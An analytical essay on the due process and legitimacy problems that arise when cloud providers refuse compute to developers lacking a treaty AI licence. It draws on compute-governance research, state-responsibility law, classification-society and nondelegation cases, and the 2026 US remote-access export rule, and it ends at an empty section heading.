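# Legitimacy and due process when private cloud companies enforce international AI licences

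## How a treaty AI licence would be enforced through cloud companies

Some proposals for governing advanced AI would allow only developers licensed under an international agreement to carry out the largest training runs (the long computations in which a model learns from data). Cloud companies would refuse to host these runs for anyone else. A treaty AI licence is permission to train or run an AI system above a set size, under rules that states have agreed by treaty. A national or international licensing authority would grant, refuse or withdraw it. As of December 2026 no such treaty exists, but there is a small research literature on how enforcement would work, a handful of draft agreements, and some American rules that took partial steps toward such a system.

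Cloud providers rent out computing power in their data centres. The few largest, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Having these companies refuse customers raises questions of due process and legitimacy. Due process means the procedures a decision-maker owes someone before or after a decision that harms them: notice, reasons, a hearing, an impartial decision-maker and a remedy. Legitimacy can mean that a body has the right to rule, or only that the people under it believe it does.

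### Why the data centre is the point of control

Training a frontier model, one that matches or exceeds the best existing systems, takes tens of thousands of specialised chips working together. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024), the fullest account of cloud companies as enforcers, estimates that a training run of 10²⁶ operations (single multiplications or additions) needs about 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 days. Few developers can afford to build a cluster that large, and many rent from cloud companies instead.

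Cloud providers are a convenient point at which a regulator can enforce a licence. Inspectors can count chips, and the chips' owners are mostly known. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owning company. One provider serves many developers, and can already tell from the size of their orders which few might be training a frontier model. The regulator can also use the provider's information to avoid relying only on what the developer reports. Governments have long used private companies this way. Airlines check passengers' identities and deny boarding, and banks screen customers for money laundering.

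Renting out computing power has a further advantage over selling chips. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023) compares controls on the two. Once a chip has left the country, the exporting state has little say over who ends up with it or what they do with it. A cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and can shut off access at any stage. This is a fairly strong argument for enforcement through cloud companies, because the alternative to a precise control is often a ban on a whole country. However, the ability to shut off access also means that a mistaken refusal takes effect at once.

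The arrangement is weakest where the developer and the cloud provider are the same firm or close partners. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover in-house computing too, but they admit that such firms have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports. The rules could also affect competition.

### Four roles, and what a provider can actually do

Heim and colleagues give the provider four roles. As a securer, it protects a developer's model and data from theft. As a record keeper, it stores information about who its customers are and how much computing power they use. As a verifier, it checks whether customers are who they claim to be and whether their jobs match what they declared. As an enforcer, it restricts or cuts off access when a customer breaks the rules. One of the paper's examples is a customer who lacks a developer's licence.

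They then asked which of these jobs a provider could do with the tools of 2024. They judged record keeping highly feasible, because providers already log customer details and chip-hours to send bills. Ordinary security measures would probably stop opportunistic attackers but not a hostile state's hackers. Checking identities, recognising a large training run and estimating its size all looked feasible or likely to be. But a provider cannot confirm which data went into a model, or whether the developer ran a particular safety test, without seeing the customer's code and data, which providers promise not to look at. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to let a customer prove one fact about a job while hiding the rest, may change that, though in 2024 nobody had fully validated it for this use.

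Closing a customer's account is highly feasible, and cloud providers already do it. They cannot currently block one particular model without inspecting what the customer runs. A provider can also take milder steps, such as stopping a suspicious job, slowing it or reducing the number of chips, but if it cannot see what the job contains, it has to choose among these steps based on the job's size and pattern of activity.

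Heim and colleagues cite classifiers that used those patterns to tell AI jobs apart across ten model designs with 95% accuracy, on a dataset of over 3,000 jobs. They acknowledge that researchers in this field mostly generated the test jobs themselves, on a small number of hardware set-ups, and that jobs are harder to classify when customers try to disguise them. Even at 95% accuracy, a provider that classified 1,000 jobs would get about 50 wrong, which Heim and colleagues concede may be too many when a false alarm goes to a regulator. "Likely feasible" therefore seems a fair description of using classifiers to pick out jobs for closer review, but too generous for using them to refuse jobs automatically.

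### From order to refusal

Take an invented case. A mid-sized developer in country A holds a valid treaty AI licence from A's licensing authority, good for one training run of up to 5 × 10²⁴ operations. It has booked 4,000 H100s for 60 days with a cloud provider whose headquarters are in country B, and the machines stand in country C. Ten days before the run is due to begin, the provider refuses. (Refusal covers any decision to deny, limit, suspend or end access, so a "temporary hold" would count as well.)

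No law sets out the steps that would lead to this point, but the research describes most of them. The provider first has to identify the customer. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, borrow the method from banking. The provider would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and board members, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who exercises substantial control over the company or owns at least 25% of it. It would check these against government registries and sanctions lists. It would also look for signs of high risk and report them to the government: a director with a current post at a research institution in a "country of concern", internet addresses in such a country, funding of unclear origin, or a request for far more computing power than leading models normally need. A clerk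 can look up some of these signs, but others, like "significant ties" to a country, require judgment.

Next the provider has to match the customer to a licence. Heim and colleagues suggest that regulators could forbid providers from supplying compute for a run above the threshold until the developer proves it has approval. This would need formal rules on who may have access at what scale, formal channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between the two, all of which they list as work still to be done. In the example, a compliance officer in B must establish that a document from A is genuine, is still in force and covers this run. Even matching the licence to the customer may take some time if the licence names the parent company but a subsidiary signed the cloud contract.

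The provider then estimates how much computation the job will use. The simplest method is to multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, the length of the rental and utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. At 34% utilisation, which Heim and colleagues assumed for their 60,000-chip figure, the developer's order comes to about 4.4 × 10²⁴ operations, which is within the licence's limit. At 40% it comes to 5.2 × 10²⁴, which is over the limit. A cautious provider that assumed 100% utilisation would get 1.3 × 10²⁵, more than twice the limit.

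Power draw, network traffic and counters on the chips give a better measure of what a job is consuming, but only once it is running, so a provider cannot use them ten days beforehand. Egan and Heim also note that developers rarely get a model right first time, so they may rent two to four times the computing power that the training run itself uses. A provider that counts everything on the bill will therefore overstate the run.

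A dishonest developer could complicate the estimate further by splitting a run among several providers so that each saw only a small part. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier, because a next-generation model needs roughly ten times the computing power of the last one, and a developer would need more than ten large providers to stay under a threshold set just above current models. They still want providers to share information about big customers, as do Egan and Heim. A provider might then refuse an order partly because of something a competitor reported.

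In the last step, the provider serves, pauses or refuses the customer. Egan and Heim propose that the provider set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, and end access if the customer reaches it without having passed the identity checks. The government could also direct a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that had violated the scheme. The provider would keep records of whom it had served and denied, to help investigators and demonstrate its own compliance, which are purposes that serve the regulator more than the customer.

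### Two kinds of mistake

The developer in A cannot tell from the refusal alone what went wrong. Its licence is valid, so the most likely explanation is an application error, a mistake by the cloud provider in applying a correct licensing decision. The provider may have confused one of the owners with a sanctioned person of the same name, or assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 34%. The provider could correct either mistake itself.

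Suppose instead that A's licensing authority had withdrawn the licence the week before because of a false report. The provider would then be right to refuse, since its job is to check for a licence and there isn't one. This is a licensing error, a mistake by the authority about who should hold a licence. The provider in B cannot correct it, however careful it is, so the developer has to go back to the authority in A.

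Some cases don't fit clearly into either category. For example, the authority might renew a licence but forget to update the register that providers consult. The developer would then have no access to chips, even though the authority decided correctly and the provider read the register correctly. In practice, this belongs with the licensing errors, because only the authority can correct the register.

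### What the treaty drafts provide

Few proposals would have cloud companies enforce an AI licence. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international AI agreements and found that two would have compute providers check their customers. One is by Miotti and colleagues (2025). The other is *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), in which Al Ramiah and colleagues propose a "Compute Pause Button", a worldwide regime to prevent training runs above a critical size. Four of the eight require an authority's approval before training, and two license developers or users. Only the proposal by Miotti and colleagues combines a developer licence with checks by the provider.

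A customer check falls short of a duty to refuse unlicensed customers, and Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison does not list such a duty separately. The closest thing is a restriction on cloud access for countries outside the agreement, which appears in one draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), by Scher and colleagues. That restriction depends on the customer's country, not on whether the customer holds a licence. To monitor countries inside the agreement, the draft relies on the treaty body's own staff, who may examine the training data of monitored runs. A treaty licence combined with a company's duty to refuse anyone without one is therefore, at present, more a composite of several proposals than the text of any one draft.

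The same draft also shows how much depends on the computation threshold. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of the field, notes that proposals commonly regulate AI above a set amount of training computation. Scher and colleagues would start monitoring at 10²² operations, which 16 H100s would reach in around a week. Heim and colleagues worked with a figure ten thousand times as high, 10²⁶, and their case for enforcement through cloud companies depends on there being few customers to check, all of them large companies with lawyers. If a treaty set its licence threshold anywhere near 10²², university groups and small firms would need licences too, and providers would have to make far more decisions about customers far less able to contest them.

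*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) surveys the technical means of enforcement and finds that the mechanisms regulators could deploy now have limited use for a treaty, while most of those that would suit a treaty still need research. A treaty signed soon would have to rely on the mechanisms available now.

Since one order can involve three countries, Egan and Heim (2023) and Heim and colleagues both want an intergovernmental body modelled on the Financial Action Task Force. The G7 countries set up the Task Force in 1989 to combat money laundering. It issues 40 recommendations, which member states put into their own law, and publishes lists of jurisdictions that fall short. A similar body for computing power would share information about risks and align national rules. States could put pressure on outsiders by withholding advanced chips. Heim and colleagues see a weakness in the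 comparison because most governments have strong reasons to stop organised crime, while some might prefer to attract AI companies with lax rules. Such a body would also do little directly to help the refused developer, because the Task Force deals with states and their laws, and a person whose bank has closed an account cannot take the case there.

### The American rules behind the proposals

Much of this research drew its legal basis from the United States. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, told the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring cloud companies to report any foreign customer that trained a large AI model, initially one above 10²⁶ operations. The Department of Commerce (2024) published its proposal the following January. The proposal also drew on President Trump's Executive Order 13984, of 2021, which called for identity checks on foreign holders of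 American cloud accounts. According to the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), providers would have to run customer identification programmes, and the government could impose "special measures" to restrict malicious actors' access.

As Heim and colleagues read the proposal, the government could make a provider cut off an account, or a whole jurisdiction, only where foreign customers had a demonstrated pattern of malicious cyber activity. The proposal did not provide for refusing service because a developer lacked a licence. Its identity checks applied to all foreign customers, not just those working on frontier AI. Heim and colleagues note that critics thought these broader checks were ineffective against cyber threats and bad for privacy and the competitiveness of American providers.

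President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 within hours of returning to office on 20 January 2025, as *Legal Brief* reports. He left his own Executive Order 13984 in place, so the identity checks kept their legal basis, but the reporting of AI training lost the order that had called for it. AGORA, a database of AI legislation, lists the rule as proposed and not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* (2024), based on a copy from March 2025. American export controls have since been extended to rented computing power under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The licences under that rule are national and are not based on an AI treaty.

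### What a wrongly refused customer could do

The proposals contain very little on due process. Heim and colleagues give it one clause in some forty pages, writing that a licensing scheme should be "supplemented by a process for appeal and corrective action". They do not specify who would hear the appeal, how quickly, or whether the developer would bring it against the regulator or the provider. They also explicitly leave the legal side of an international scheme to later work. These omissions are reasonable in a paper meant to show what is technically possible and to start a debate, but the best-developed case for enforcement through cloud companies therefore leaves out most of what due process requires.

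*From Compute to Coercion*, a 2026 conference abstract, begins to address the international law. It proposes that states could regulate cloud providers to meet their duty of due diligence, which requires a state to take reasonable steps to prevent certain harms to other states. It does not claim that the companies themselves bear this duty. The developer in A still has ten days and three legal systems to choose from, and it remains unsettled whether a company or a state refused it.

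## When a company acts on behalf of a state

Whether the provider or a state has refused the developer depends largely on what country B's law requires the provider to do. B could write that law in at least three ways.

State B could make the provider a delegate by giving it a power that normally belongs to government. For example, the law might let the provider suspend a treaty AI licence when it suspects a false declaration, and require every other provider to honour the suspension. B could instead use the provider as an intermediary that checks identities, measures computing jobs and reports to a regulator, which decides what to do. Or B could forbid companies to supply computing power above the threshold to anyone without a licence. The provider would then be an ordinary seller obeying a law, like a shopkeeper who may not sell alcohol to children.

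A delegate should give the developer roughly the same due process as a public authority. The state it acts for should supervise it and answer for its mistakes. An intermediary owes most of its duties to the regulator. It must measure accurately, keep records and pass on any evidence the customer supplies, while the regulator holds the hearing. A seller obeying a ban owes the customer only what their contract and general commercial law require, so any due process has to come from the state, through the licensing decision and the courts.

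*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes delegating the certification of AI developers to private bodies that the government would authorise and oversee. Developers could choose whether to join, and certified developers would be protected from compensation claims when users misused their models. A developer without a certificate would lack that protection but could still train models, whereas a developer that every cloud company refuses may not be able to train at all. Cloud companies given that much power would need stricter procedures than a voluntary certifier.

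Most research on cloud enforcement describes providers as "regulatory intermediaries", as *From Compute to Coercion* notes. The political scientists Kenneth Abbott, David Levi-Faur and Duncan Snidal developed the theory behind that term in 2017. Their model has a regulator, a target whose behaviour the regulator wants to change, and an intermediary, which is anyone who works with the regulator, directly or indirectly, to change it. Auditors and certifiers are typical examples. Regulators use intermediaries for expertise, staff or access they lack, but risk that the intermediaries will pursue their own interests.

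The theory explains why a regulator would want a cloud provider's help. It is less useful to the refused developer, because the definition is broad enough to cover a delegate, an informant and arguably a seller obeying a ban. *From Compute to Coercion* would set a provider's duties according to five factors: the severity and likelihood of the harm, the provider's knowledge, its degree of control, the means available to it, and its leverage over the customer. None of these factors accounts for the damage a mistaken suspension does to the customer, although the abstract calls for targeted suspensions and proportionate regulation.

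### Is the refusal a public act?

The argument that the developer has a claim to due process has three steps:

1. The provider's refusal is a public act.
2. A public act that harms a particular person requires due process.
3. Therefore someone owes the developer due process.

Step 2 is fairly safe because it covers only decisions about particular people. Parliaments don't hold a hearing for everyone a general law affects. Step 3 leaves open whether the provider, B or the licensing authority owes the process. Most of the disagreement is about step 1.

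One reply to step 1 is that a seller may choose its customers. In *United States v. Colgate & Co.* (1919), the US Supreme Court recognised that a trader in an entirely private business may generally decide whom to deal with, so long as it isn't trying to create or maintain a monopoly. A cloud provider could refuse the developer because the developer had poor credit, or because another customer would pay more for the same chips. On this view, the treaty only gives the provider one more reason to refuse a customer it was already free to refuse.

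This reply works for some refusals, but it seems weak here. The provider had accepted a booking for 4,000 chips and presumably wanted the money. If it backed out only because it faced a penalty under B's law, the law had taken the choice away. The developer also can't go to another provider in B, as a rejected customer normally would, because the same ban binds them all.

However, a state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it coerced or strongly encouraged it, so it isn't enough to show that the law caused a refusal. A shopkeeper who misreads the date on an adult's identity card may refuse to sell them beer because of a law, but few people would say that the state refused the sale. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), patients argued that they had a constitutional right to notice and a hearing when nursing homes decided to move them to lower levels of care. The state regulated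 the homes, paid for much of the care and adjusted the patients' benefits after a move. The US Supreme Court still held that the decisions were private, because they rested on medical judgments under standards that the state had not set.

Suppose B applied the same test. If the provider refuses because the official register lists the developer's licence as withdrawn, both the rule and the fact come from a state, and step 1 looks sound. If the provider refuses because it assumed 40% utilisation when the true figure was 34%, it has made its own mistake in applying a limit set by the state. If it refuses because its lawyers decided that customers from A were not worth the trouble, the refusal is mostly a private choice. This is awkward for the developer, because the more the provider relies on its own judgment, the more application errors it can make and the harder it becomes to call the result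 a public act.

A better argument doesn't depend on step 1. The ban is a public act, whoever made the refusal, and B can foresee that companies will sometimes misapply it. If B enforces the ban through companies and provides no way to correct their mistakes, B is responsible for that omission. The European Court of Human Rights reasoned similarly in *Costello-Roberts v United Kingdom* (1993), a case about corporal punishment in a private school, when it held that a state cannot escape its obligations by delegating them to private bodies. The comparison is limited because the state already had obligations to the schoolboy, while nobody has a recognised right to rent 4,000 chips. It supports a duty to provide some remedy but gives little guidance on how generous that remedy must be.

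### When international law treats the refusal as a state's

A would need to show more than this to bring a claim against B on the developer's behalf. The usual starting point is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001). The Commission is a United Nations body of legal experts. Its articles are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Three of the articles deal with private conduct that might count as a state's.

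*Article 5* (Viñuales and Hailes, 2026) sets out the rule that the conduct of a body outside the state's own organs counts as the state's if the state's law empowers that body "to exercise elements of the governmental authority" and it is acting in that capacity at the time. The International Law Commission describes this as a narrow category. The law has to authorise the conduct specifically as an exercise of public authority, and general regulation of an industry isn't enough. The Commission's examples include private firms that guard prisoners and airlines with delegated immigration powers.

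A plain ban on serving unlicensed customers would therefore probably fall outside Article 5, while a law letting providers suspend licences would probably fall within it. In the second case, the state would also be responsible for the provider's errors in applying the law, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for a delegate's conduct even when the delegate exceeds its authority or ignores instructions. B couldn't defend itself by arguing that the provider got the utilisation wrong.

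Article 8 covers private persons who act on a state's instructions, or under its direction or control, even if they have no governmental power. If an official in B told the provider to stop serving this developer, the refusal would count as B's act. Egan and Heim's scheme would lead to such instructions, since the government could direct a provider to pause or stop service. A statute addressed to every provider is harder to fit under the article, since it names no customer. The provider's dependence on B's government for contracts would not be enough, because the state must direct or control the particular operation.

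Under Article 11, private conduct counts as an act of a state if the state "acknowledges and adopts" it as its own. If the developer complained and B's ministry replied that it had reviewed the refusal and was maintaining it as a measure under the treaty, that would probably be adoption. A spokesperson's remark that the provider had behaved responsibly would not be, because the Commission distinguishes adoption from approval or support.

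Responsibility for a licensing error is easier to assign. If the licensing authority is part of A's government, its decisions count as A's under the ordinary rule for state organs, and the articles on private conduct do not apply. If the authority is an international body, the Commission's separate, later articles, *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011), apply instead. Country C, where the machines are located, would normally be responsible only if its own law or officials had caused the refusal.

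Even if A shows that the refusal was B's act, under Article 2 it must also show that the refusal breached an international obligation of B. No general rule obliges a state to let foreigners rent computing power, so A would have to find an obligation in the AI treaty itself, in an investment treaty that guarantees fair treatment, or in a human rights treaty. If the drafters of an AI treaty want refused developers to have due process, the safest course is to make it an obligation of each member state, whether the authority or a company made the mistake. Otherwise the developer could go without computing power for years while states argue over attribution.

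### What ship inspection adds

In shipping, private firms already apply treaty rules for states. The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) requires a ship to carry safety certificates from its flag state, the country that registers it. Many flag states have few inspectors, so SOLAS lets them entrust the work to organisations they recognise, mostly classification societies. These are private firms that also "class" ships for owners and insurers, which means grading the ships against the firm's own technical rules.

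A state that delegates ship inspections to a classification society remains responsible for them. Under SOLAS, it must guarantee that the inspections are complete and efficient. A code of the International Maritime Organization, binding since 2015, requires a written agreement between the state and the society and a programme of oversight. In the European Union, Directive 2009/15/EC requires member states to check the societies that work for them at least every two years. It also entitles a state to compensation from the society if a court holds the state liable for an accident that the society caused through gross negligence.

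The ferry *Al Salam Boccaccio 98*, which sailed under Panama's flag, sank in the Red Sea in 2006 with the loss of more than 1,000 lives. In *LG v Rina*, survivors and victims' relatives sued the Italian classification society Rina in Genoa, arguing that its negligent classification and certification had caused the disaster. Rina said it had acted for Panama and claimed immunity, the rule that one state's courts don't judge another state's sovereign acts. But the ship's owners had chosen and paid Rina, as IISTL's *Classification societies are commercial* (2020) points out. The plaintiffs replied that Rina had applied technical rules that left it no discretion and had nothing to do with a state's political decisions, according to the legal blog Conflict of Laws.

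The EU's Court of Justice largely agreed with the victims. In *LG and Others v Rina SpA* (2020), it held that acting on a state's behalf does not by itself amount to exercising public power, meaning power beyond the ordinary legal rules that govern relations between private persons. Rina only checked whether the ship met requirements that Panama had set. The Court reasoned that if a society withdraws a certificate, the ship can no longer sail because the law imposes that penalty, not because the society has any decision-making power of its own. According to the Court's *Press Release No 56/20* (2020), the firms could rely on immunity only so far as their work involved exercising Panama's public powers. The judges in Genoa had to decide how far it did, and to make sure that immunity would not leave the victims without access to a court.

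The developer's case looks similar, because a provider that compares a licence with an order, and refuses the order if they don't match, is doing much what Rina did. A European court that followed *Rina* would probably not let such a provider claim A's or B's immunity. The developer could then sue, though it might struggle to win under contract or negligence law.

In *Rina* and *Blum*, the courts were answering different questions. The Court of Justice asked whether a company could use a state's immunity to avoid being sued, and the US Supreme Court asked whether patients could hold a private decision to constitutional standards. This is why Rina's work could be private because it applied fixed rules, while the nursing homes' decisions in *Blum* were private because the homes used their own judgment. There is no contradiction in letting a developer sue a provider for misreading a licence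 and also holding the state to account for the rule the provider was applying.

A licence scheme on the shipping model would need a written agreement listing each provider's tasks, technical rules detailed enough to settle most cases (including which utilisation figure to assume), regular state inspections, and terms on who pays for mistakes. The model would have to be adapted so that state inspectors examine a sample of refusals as well as approvals, because the refused developer complains that a provider has been too strict, whereas the victims in *Rina* complained that an inspector had been too lenient.

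### The American limit on private power

If country B were the United States, where the largest hyperscalers have their headquarters, the scheme would also face a constitutional limit. The private nondelegation doctrine bars the federal government from giving a private party governmental authority without supervision. The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces it to two disputes over coal. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the largest coal producers and the miners negotiate wages and hours that bound everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a scheme in which boards of producers proposed minimum prices but a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the doctrine, private parties may help an agency as long as they "function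 subordinately" to it.

The Court applied this test again in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). A private non-profit company helps the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) run a fund that supports affordable phone and internet service. The company estimates the fund's costs and the revenues of the telecoms carriers that pay into it, and the FCC uses these figures to set the carriers' contributions. The challengers objected that the FCC rubber-stamped the company's figures. The Court thought it was enough that the figures could not take effect without the FCC's approval, "regardless of how freely given". The FCC also appoints the company's board and approves its budget.

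Refusing a customer is more like enforcing a rule than recommending a figure, so the litigation over horse racing is a closer comparison. In 2020 Congress empowered a private corporation, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, to write and enforce national rules on doping and track safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in 2022 that the corporation's rule-making was not subordinate to the FTC, and Congress responded by letting the FTC change the rules. The dispute then moved to the corporation's enforcement powers, which let it open investigations, impose fines and sue without asking the FTC first.

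Two appeals courts have since disagreed. The Sixth Circuit's *State of Oklahoma v. United States* (2025) upheld the law because the FTC has the final say. Administrative judges, and potentially the FTC, can review the corporation's penalties, and the FTC could write rules that required its permission before any enforcement action. The Fifth Circuit struck down the enforcement provisions in June 2026. It considered review at the end insufficient, since a penalty takes effect at once unless a judge or the FTC suspends it, and someone facing a long case may settle before any review. On this practical point the Fifth Circuit's reasoning is stronger, at least for a customer with a training run due in ten days. The Sixth Circuit's ruling is also limited, because the challengers attacked the law as a whole and had to show that it could never operate validly. A particular person might still win on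 particular facts.

Both sides have petitioned the Supreme Court, and the federal government wants it to reverse the Fifth Circuit. The petitions were pending on 8 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. Meanwhile, the corporation, which calls itself HISA, has kept working. It announced new charges in August and hired an enforcement lawyer in October.

A simple ban on serving unlicensed customers might avoid the doctrine, because any company can decline a sale without governmental authority, but a law that let providers suspend licences or penalise customers would not. To satisfy the Sixth Circuit, the Commerce Department would probably need the power to write the rules for such decisions and to review them afterwards. To satisfy the Fifth Circuit, it would probably have to approve each suspension before it took effect, or at least be able to overrule the provider's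 decision to act. A careful drafter would plan for the Fifth Circuit's stricter test until the Supreme Court settles the question.

Neither version would help the developer much. Under *Consumers' Research* an agency can approve whatever the company sends it, and the doctrine doesn't entitle the developer to reasons or a hearing. The due process reasoning in *Carter Coal* may be more useful. The Court objected there to giving private businesses power over others in the same trade, whose interests "may be and often are adverse" to their own. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all build AI models and rent out chips, so a developer they refused could be a competitor.

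## How much judgment the cloud provider exercises

People who draft a licence scheme can to some extent limit errors in applying its rules, because the wording of those rules determines how much the cloud provider has to decide for itself.

Discretion is the freedom to choose between decisions that the rules allow. In the 1960s, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished three senses of the word. A sergeant who may pick any five soldiers for a patrol has discretion because no standard governs the choice, while a sergeant who must take the five most experienced has it because applying that standard requires judgment. In the third sense, an official has discretion when nobody can review the official's decision. A provider enforcing an AI licence under a treaty would mostly be like the second sergeant, and its judgment would also be final if nobody reviewed its refusals.

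A check is clerical if any two careful people with the same records would get the same answer, for example when checking whether a licence number is valid today. An evaluation requires weighing evidence against a standard, and careful people can disagree about the result. Deciding whether someone else controls a customer is an evaluation, and so is deciding whether two jobs are part of one training run. The distinction has little to do with effort, since counting 4,000 chips is tedious but still clerical.

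Even a one-sentence ban on serving unlicensed developers above a threshold requires some judgment from the provider. The provider can look up the licence, but it must decide whether a subsidiary may use its parent's licence, whether a reseller's order is really for someone else, and whether a job is training a model or running a finished one for users.

American chip export rules already combine numerical tests with tests that require judgment. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allows case-by-case review of some chip sales to China. According to the law firm Pillsbury, shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half the volume shipped to American customers. The buyer also needs customer checks that prevent unauthorised remote access, and someone has to judge whether those checks are good enough.

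### The American rule on rented chips

The closest working example of cloud companies enforcing such rules is BIS's interim final rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November 2026. It is meant to stop companies based in Macau, China and other countries under an American arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the export regulations) from renting chips abroad that they may not buy. The restriction depends on where a company is based, not on whether it holds a developer's licence, but the rule does make private firms work out whom they may supply with large amounts of computing power.

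The licence requirement applies to the chips. BIS advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing capacity over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that has passed the House of Representatives, would let BIS regulate remote access directly, according to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*. For now, the November rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world, or to transfer them within a country, if the data centre will provide "significant" computing power to a covered company.

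The exporter therefore needs the licence, or, if a data centre takes on such customers after it has the chips, its owner or operator usually does. The customer doesn't apply. BIS reviews applications case by case and decides whether to allow the service, but the company has to recognise that it needs a licence.

A company needs a licence only if it has "knowledge" of the prohibited use. American export regulations have long defined knowledge to include awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer this awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts. A provider therefore can't protect itself by asking no questions, and it must interpret the answers it gets. If a customer is registered in Ireland but its engineers all log in from Shenzhen, the customer may be a Chinese company's subsidiary or an Irish firm with a Chinese contractor.

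"Significant" sounds like a matter of judgment, but the rule gives it a number: more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The standard data-centre version of Nvidia's H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

- 989 × 16 = 15,824 TPP per chip
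- 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 chips

The developer in A ordered 4,000 H100s, or about 63 million TPP, which is more than five times the threshold.

TPP measures how fast the chips could work, not how much work they do, so the provider doesn't have to estimate utilisation. The dispute over 34% and 40% in the developer's case couldn't arise. But TPP is a cruder measure of what a customer can train, because 800 chips rented for a day count the same as 800 chips rented for a year.

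Choosing a precise number also takes judgment. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which BIS never enforced and has now rescinded, had an exception for "low amounts of compute" (Faegre Drinker, 2025), up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each recipient, or about 1,700 H100s. That limit applied to chips shipped rather than rented, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they show how much official views of a small amount can differ. It is still better for a government to make that choice once, in public, than for each provider to make it privately.

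The rule also counts capacity across "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Most large cloud networks do some of this, so an operator has to judge how much integration makes two sites count as linked. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the computing power that serves covered customers from the rest, and lists how to add up capacity among the main issues for industry to raise with BIS.

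A company is covered if its headquarters, or those of its ultimate parent, are in a D:5 country or Macau. The provider can usually look this up, although a chain of holding companies may hide the parent. The duty to investigate is broader than this test, because BIS requires "robust due diligence" on customers, including any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in those places. A provider may therefore find a small Chinese shareholding that doesn't trigger the licence requirement, and have to decide whether it is evidence of something that does.

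Data centres that were already serving covered companies have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". The deadline itself requires little judgment, but a provider still has to work out which of its existing customers it applies to.

Commercial recommender systems, the software that shops and social networks use to choose what to show people, are also exempt. This exemption is hard for a cloud provider to apply because, as Heim and colleagues explained, a provider generally can't see what a job contains. It has to trust the customer or infer the use from patterns of activity.

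A separate exclusion exempts companies that are headquartered in the United States, or whose ultimate parent is, from the licence requirement for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The exclusion depends on monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). It doesn't exempt American cloud companies from the remote-access control, which is a different part of the rule.

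| Term in the rule | What the company has to establish | Kind of test |
|---|---|---|
| More than 12,000,000 TPP | Number and model of chips | Clerical |
| 90-day period | Whether the service began before publication | Clerical |
| US-headquartered exclusion (chip shipments only) | Location of headquarters, reports filed | Mostly clerical |
| Ultimate parent | Who is at the top of the ownership chain | Clerical if records are complete, otherwise evaluative |
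| Linked data centres | Whether several sites work as one | Evaluative |
| Commercial recommender system | What the customer's job is for | Evaluative |
| "Knowledge" | What the known facts make highly probable | Evaluative |
| "Robust" due diligence | How much investigation is enough | Evaluative |

Providers can settle most ordinary cases using the clerical terms. A provider may need only minutes to clear a Norwegian university's order for 200 H100s, as long as the university isn't ordering on someone else's behalf. The evaluative terms matter for customers with complicated ownership or unusual jobs, who are also the most likely to be wrongly refused.

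Companies had little time to work out what these terms meant, because the rule took effect three days after its text became public. It runs to 132 pages, and the Commerce Department issued it without prior notice and comment, according to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026). By early December, the research firm SemiAnalysis had tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). That total doesn't separate deals the rule forbids from deals companies dropped out of caution, so it can't show how many refusals were mistaken.

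A refused customer has very little recourse. BIS explains the duties of exporters, chip factories and data centres at length but doesn't mention any right for the customer to receive notice or reasons, or to appeal. The general export regulations let anyone "directly and adversely affected" by a BIS administrative action appeal to the head of BIS. But if a provider turns a customer away without applying for a licence, BIS has taken no action in that customer's case. The customer can ask the provider to apply, or sue if their contract allows it. It can also comment on the rule until 19 January 2027, which might change the rule but wouldn't decide the customer's own case.

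### Three hard cases

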